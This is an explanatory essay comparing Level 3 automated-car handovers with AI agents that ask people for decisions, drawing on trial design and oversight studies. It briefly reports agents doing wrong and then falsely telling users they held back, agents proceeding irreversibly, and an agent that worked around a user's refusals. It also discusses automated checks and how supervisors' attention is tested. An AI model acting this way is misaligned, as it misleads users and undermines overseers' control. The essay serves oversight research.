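Koopman and Widen object to judging automated cars by net risk alone. They agree that such a car should be no more dangerous overall than a human driver in comparable conditions, but they consider this only one of several requirements.

Their main worry is who gets hurt. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but all the remaining victims are children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept it, despite the lower total. A less extreme version could happen at Level 3. A system might prevent hundreds of minor collisions between cars in traffic jams, while drivers who had just taken over hit a few more motorcyclists passing between the lanes. The people in the cars would benefit, but motorcyclists who never agreed to the risk would be harmed.

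Koopman and Widen argue that a good average safety record does not excuse negligence, and they want to hold the computer to the same standard as a human driver. A person who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty if they kill somebody by running a red light. Under this standard, a manufacturer whose Level 3 car hands over control too late for any reasonable driver to cope could not defend itself by pointing to crashes the car had prevented.

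One reply is that automated cars should be introduced once they are even 10% safer than human drivers, because more people would die each year during the wait for something better. Kalra and Groves make this argument in a report that Koopman and Widen cite and dispute. Manual driving also distributes harm unfairly, and rejecting a system that halves deaths means accepting the deaths it would have prevented and having to explain that decision to the victims' families.

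This reply is strong for a technology that could replace most driving, but weak for Level 3 in traffic jams. If 20,000 owners each drove 2,200 miles a year with the system on, the equivalent of 440 five-mile jams, they would cover 44 million miles. Driving those miles by hand would involve about 0.45 deaths a year at the national rate, and probably fewer because jams are slow. Even a perfect system would therefore save less than one life in two years, so regulators can justify spending that time finding out who gets hurt. Waiting could lead to many more deaths if millions of people would otherwise use the system at full motorway speed.

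Koopman and Widen are right about what makes a car acceptable, but whether Level 3 is safer than manual driving is a narrower question, and net harm is the natural measure for it. A study can report net harm and then break it down by who was injured and what the car did wrong.

### A study that could answer the question

The best design would be a randomised trial. A carmaker would recruit owners of one model who all want Level 3 and have the hardware for it. A lottery would give half the feature immediately and the rest a year later, at no charge. Because everyone wanted the feature and chance decided who got it first, the two groups should be alike in age, caution and commute. The carmaker would disable hands-free Level 2 in both groups, so that the second group drove by hand while they waited.

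Every car would record when conditions allowed Level 3, whether or not the system was on. Researchers would then compare all driving under those conditions and in the two minutes after they ended. If owners switched the system off when traffic looked difficult, those miles would still count for their group, so their choice would not skew the comparison. Crashes just after a handover would also count, and the other group's driving at the end of a jam would show how many crashes to expect without Level 3.

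The main outcome would be insurance claims, including minor ones, since these are frequent enough to compare. The study would report injuries separately, broken down by who was hurt, and count near misses and unanswered takeover requests. An insurer or university should hold the data and publish its analysis plan beforehand, so the manufacturer could not choose a flattering outcome afterwards.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 7.85(*a* + *b*)/(*a* − *b*)² miles in each group, where *a* and *b* are the groups' rates per mile. The rates below are invented, and each car drives 2,200 miles a year in suitable conditions.

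| Events per million miles, without and with Level 3 | Miles needed per group | Cars per group for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 4.7 million | 2,100 |
| 10 and 7.5 | 22 million | 10,000 |
| 2 and 1 | 24 million | 11,000 |
| 2 and 1.7 | 323 million | 147,000 |

Suppose that drivers make 10 claims per million miles and that the system halves this rate when it is on. If owners used it in every suitable jam, a trial would need about 4,200 cars. Owners won't use it that often, though. If they used it in half of those jams, the rate would fall only to 7.5, and the trial would need 20,000 cars, or 4,000 for five years. Drive Pilot's American fleet was far too small for this, but the system General Motors plans for its pickups could have enough users.

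The trial would also produce some evidence about urgent handovers. If the system were on for half of 22 million miles and requested an urgent handover every 10,000 miles, it would produce about 1,100. If 11 of them led to a crash, the estimate of *q* would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. This estimate would be imprecise, but it would come from real owners, some of whom had used the system for months and might have been dozing.

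It could not detect a small loss of skill. Detecting an increase in manual driving from 2 to 2.075 crashes per million miles would take 5.7 billion miles per group. Researchers would instead have to look for changes in how owners drive manually, such as longer glances away from the road or later braking, and then judge how much these changes matter. It also could not measure the effect on deaths, since 22 million miles of average American driving involve about 0.2 deaths. To measure that effect, regulators would have to follow every Level 3 car for years and require manufacturers to report how far each had driven.

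## What does Level 3 suggest for AI agents that refer decisions to people?

An AI agent is a program, usually based on a large language model, that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. Some agents work alone and ask a person what to do when they are unsure. A Level 3 car does much the same, and several researchers have used the driving levels to describe agents.

The closest match to Level 3 is on a scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). At its third level, an agent has full autonomy in some conditions but "might ask the human to take over". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does. Going by the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), two of these roles resemble the fallback-ready user. A "consultant" supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads,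 and the agent contacts an "approver" only when it needs permission for something risky.

Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, extends the comparison to AI that rewrites a computer system's own code. The operational design domain becomes the purpose and limits that people set, and the minimal risk condition becomes a verified version of the software that the system can fall back on. Tan thinks predicting when a handover will be needed is harder for a system than doing the task, and advises designers to give the machine its own fallback instead of handing decisions to people under time pressure. Tan argues by analogy and offers no experimental evidence, so the strength of the argument depends on how closely an agent resembles a car.

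### A question about payment terms

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 40,000 customer records from two old databases into a new one. An employee in accounts starts the job in the morning and goes back to other work. After 31,000 records, the agent reaches a customer whose payment deadline is 30 days in the sales database and 60 days in the billing database. It asks the employee which to keep.

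| Level 3 driving | The records agent |
|---|---|
| Takeover request | The question about payment terms |
| Time budget | How long the agent can wait before the delay does harm, probably hours |
| Fallback-ready user | An employee who knows the customers and has the authority to decide |
| Operational design domain | The databases, types of record and actions the company allows |
| Minimal risk condition | A pause with both old databases intact and no record half-written |

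The employee is like the commuter looking up from a book. Two hours earlier, the agent merged some records that looked like duplicates, so this "customer" is really two companies with similar names, and both payment terms are correct. Someone who had followed the work might suspect this, but an employee who sees only the question will pick 30 or 60, and the agent will carry on with the wrongly merged record.

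*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's ironies to this problem. It cites research in which developers who supervised coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to fix even simple faults. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, adds that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

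The employee also sees only the cases the agent could not resolve, just as a Level 3 driver gets control when the car reaches a limit. But a case that is hard for the agent may be easy for a person. If the customer had agreed a 60-day extension by phone last week, the employee could answer in seconds, even though the answer was in neither database. That request would be like a handover at the end of a traffic jam, which is easier for the driver than one in a cloudburst.

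The limits on an agent can be less firm than those on a car. Drive Pilot will not switch on outside its mapped motorways. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent continued in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it had stayed within the limit those refusals were meant to set.

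### Does the agent know when to ask?

The employee can answer only the questions the agent asks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models recognise that they should stop. It used 263 generated pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other had a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that made it wrong to go ahead. To pass, a model had to act on the sound task and either refuse the altered one or ask for clarification. A model that always acted or always refused would score zero.

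The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of the altered ones. Conflicting evidence, the problem in the records example, was the hardest of the eight types of problem. Models passed 28% of those pairs on average, and the best model passed 40%. In one of these tasks, a file's data listed its version as 2024, while a registry listed 2025.

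An agent that fails to notice a conflict resembles a car that misses a hazard and so gives no warning. Suppose 20 of a company's records conflict, and the agent notices only 12 and asks an employee about them. The employee answers 12 sensible questions and has good reason to think the other records are fine.

The agents' failures may have a different cause from the car's, though. A car's sensors may never pick up a mattress on the road. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the agents' failures came after a tool's output had already given the model the evidence. The model went ahead anyway, which may be easier to fix than a sensor that can't detect an obstacle.

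The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Successive Claude models improved at stopping by 13 percentage points and successive Gemini models by 22, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at stopping as they got better at acting.

### How well do people check an agent's work?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that automatic checks caught in two, and had a fault that the checks missed in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

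They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For the records job, this suggests choosing somebody for their knowledge of the accounts rather than of the agent.

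Trust may also return quickly after a failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, and over the whole experiment the order of the hidden and visible faults made no difference.

Driver monitoring does not seem to transfer well to people who review an AI agent's decisions. A camera can detect that a driver is asleep, but an employee who is awake and reading the screen may not be checking the part that matters. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, heart activity and breathing, and none of these reliably showed who would catch a fault. Time spent on the task was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, although some of the difference must be time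 spent on the repair.

Researchers can also stage dangerous requests to an agent's supervisor without putting anyone at risk, which is nearly impossible on a public road. The AI company Anthropic ran such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through each coding session, a routine permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead. The testers did not know that the command would never run, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

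An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic makes this check and used the result to justify turning it on by default in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user would.

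A person would also have added little to the check. It missed 116 commands and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. One defence of Level 3 relies on such independence, but here the testers mostly caught commands that the check had also caught.

### Why a high approval rate can mislead

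Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This is weak evidence that users approve requests without checking them, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that users should approve. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but users clearly do read some requests.

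Experienced Claude Code users seem to keep paying attention, but they step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same Anthropic data, puts this share above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

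*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports a similar finding from interviews with 17 experienced developers. Besides watching the agent and reviewing its work, the developers set limits before it started and planned the work with it. A Level 3 driver has no comparable way to prepare for the next handover.

Approving every command is also a poor match for Level 3, since it is more like driving a car that asks permission at every bend. The testers' lapses after 50 requests are strong evidence against requiring such constant approval, but weaker evidence against an agent that works alone all morning and asks one question.

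### An agent can usually wait

If the employee doesn't answer, the records agent can stop where it is. The old databases still exist, the new one holds 31,000 records instead of 40,000, and the pause puts nobody in immediate danger. The employee can read the log, ring the customer and answer after lunch. The case for a machine that keeps control until the person acts is therefore stronger here than for a car, whose automatic stop may leave it in a motorway lane. Tan's warning about time pressure also mostly doesn't apply, because the employee doesn't have to answer quickly.

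The employee doesn't have to finish the job by hand, either. A takeover request returns the whole task of driving, while the agent's question passes on one decision. Waymo's robotaxis already work this way. According to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025), a car that can't interpret a situation stays in control and requests advice from staff. An employee who only gives advice needs judgement, but not the practised manual skills that Bainbridge worried about.

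Some evidence suggests that involving people helps. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compared full automation with an equal partnership between agent and human on the same tasks, and partnership improved results for most of the capable agents. It did not help all of them, because an agent has to be able to understand and use what the human tells it.

People do not always use the time they have for checking. Participants in the programming experiment decided for themselves when each task was finished and still missed most of the hidden faults. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people who approve request after request may do so because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than because they increasingly trust the agent.

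One person may also have to supervise many agents, which has no equivalent in a private car. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote operators on duty for roughly 2,000 cars, or one for every 29. Suppose an employee supervises 30 agents, and each asks two questions a day that take ten minutes each to understand. The questions would take ten hours, so to finish in eight, the employee has to spend only eight minutes on each or leave some agents idle. The employee then faces the time pressure that a single agent avoided, and it gets worse if one faulty database makes all 30 agents ask at once.

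### When pausing is costly or too late

An agent can do harm by pausing to wait for a person's answer. If the company switches off the old databases at midnight, a question at five to twelve leaves little time to respond, much like a takeover request at speed. If staff keep entering orders in the old system while the agent waits, the old and new records increasingly differ. An agent defending a computer network against an attack may have no safe way to pause.

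In other tasks, agents pause too late. When Liu and colleagues tested models on cancelling a flight and rebooking a window seat, some cancelled first and then found that no suitable seat existed, which left the traveller without a flight. Models were no better at stopping when a task involved changing something than when it only involved writing a report. In 2.6% of the runs in which a model should have stopped, it did the wrong thing and then told the user it had held back.

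Approval does not reliably prevent this kind of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine even if the script deletes files. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

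Much of the danger with a car comes from stopping, whereas with the records agent it comes from deleting the old databases before anyone has noticed that customers' records had been merged.

### Lessons for designers

| Lesson | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Let an automated check block dangerous steps, and save people for the few decisions that need them | Tested in agents |
| Ask while the agent can still undo its work | Only suggested by driving |
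| If nobody answers, stay paused | Only suggested by driving |
| Keep agents out of tasks they cannot pause safely | Only suggested by driving |
| Give the reason for the request and what has happened so far | Only suggested by driving |

The first lesson depends mainly on Anthropic's experiment, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code also goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Those requests arrive when the work is going badly and the user may not have looked at it for an hour, as in the critics' third premise about Level 3, but the user will not have just clicked through 50 harmless requests.

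The records agent should ask early, before it deletes anything, just as a car should ask its driver to take over before it reaches its motorway exit. The company could keep the old databases for a month in case the person's answer is wrong.

It is not obvious that an agent should stay paused until somebody answers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that an agent offer a list of options and apply a default if nobody answers in time. In its example, a customer with two orders mentions cancelling only one, and a support agent asks a colleague what to do. A default keeps the customer from waiting, but it is safe only if the company can reverse it. A reasonable default would be to cancel neither order until somebody replies, rather than to cancel both.

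Applying Kröger and Brettin's principle for cars to agents means keeping them out of tasks they cannot pause safely. For the records job, that might mean moving the data on a weekend when no orders are coming in.

For the last lesson, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a request should contain: the original goal, the progress so far, the reason for asking and the evidence for it, a saved state from which work can resume, and a suggested next step. In the records example, a progress summary that mentioned the merged duplicates might be enough to prevent the mistake. Including a suggested next step is riskier. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people tend to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view, and propose that people write down their own answer first. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether a busy employee does better by seeing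 the suggestion straight away or by writing down an answer first.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its supervisor catches them. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but none of these studies tested whether they improve it. If people relax again after just one correct task, as may have happened in the programming experiment, a company would have to plant errors so often that the errors themselves became a burden.
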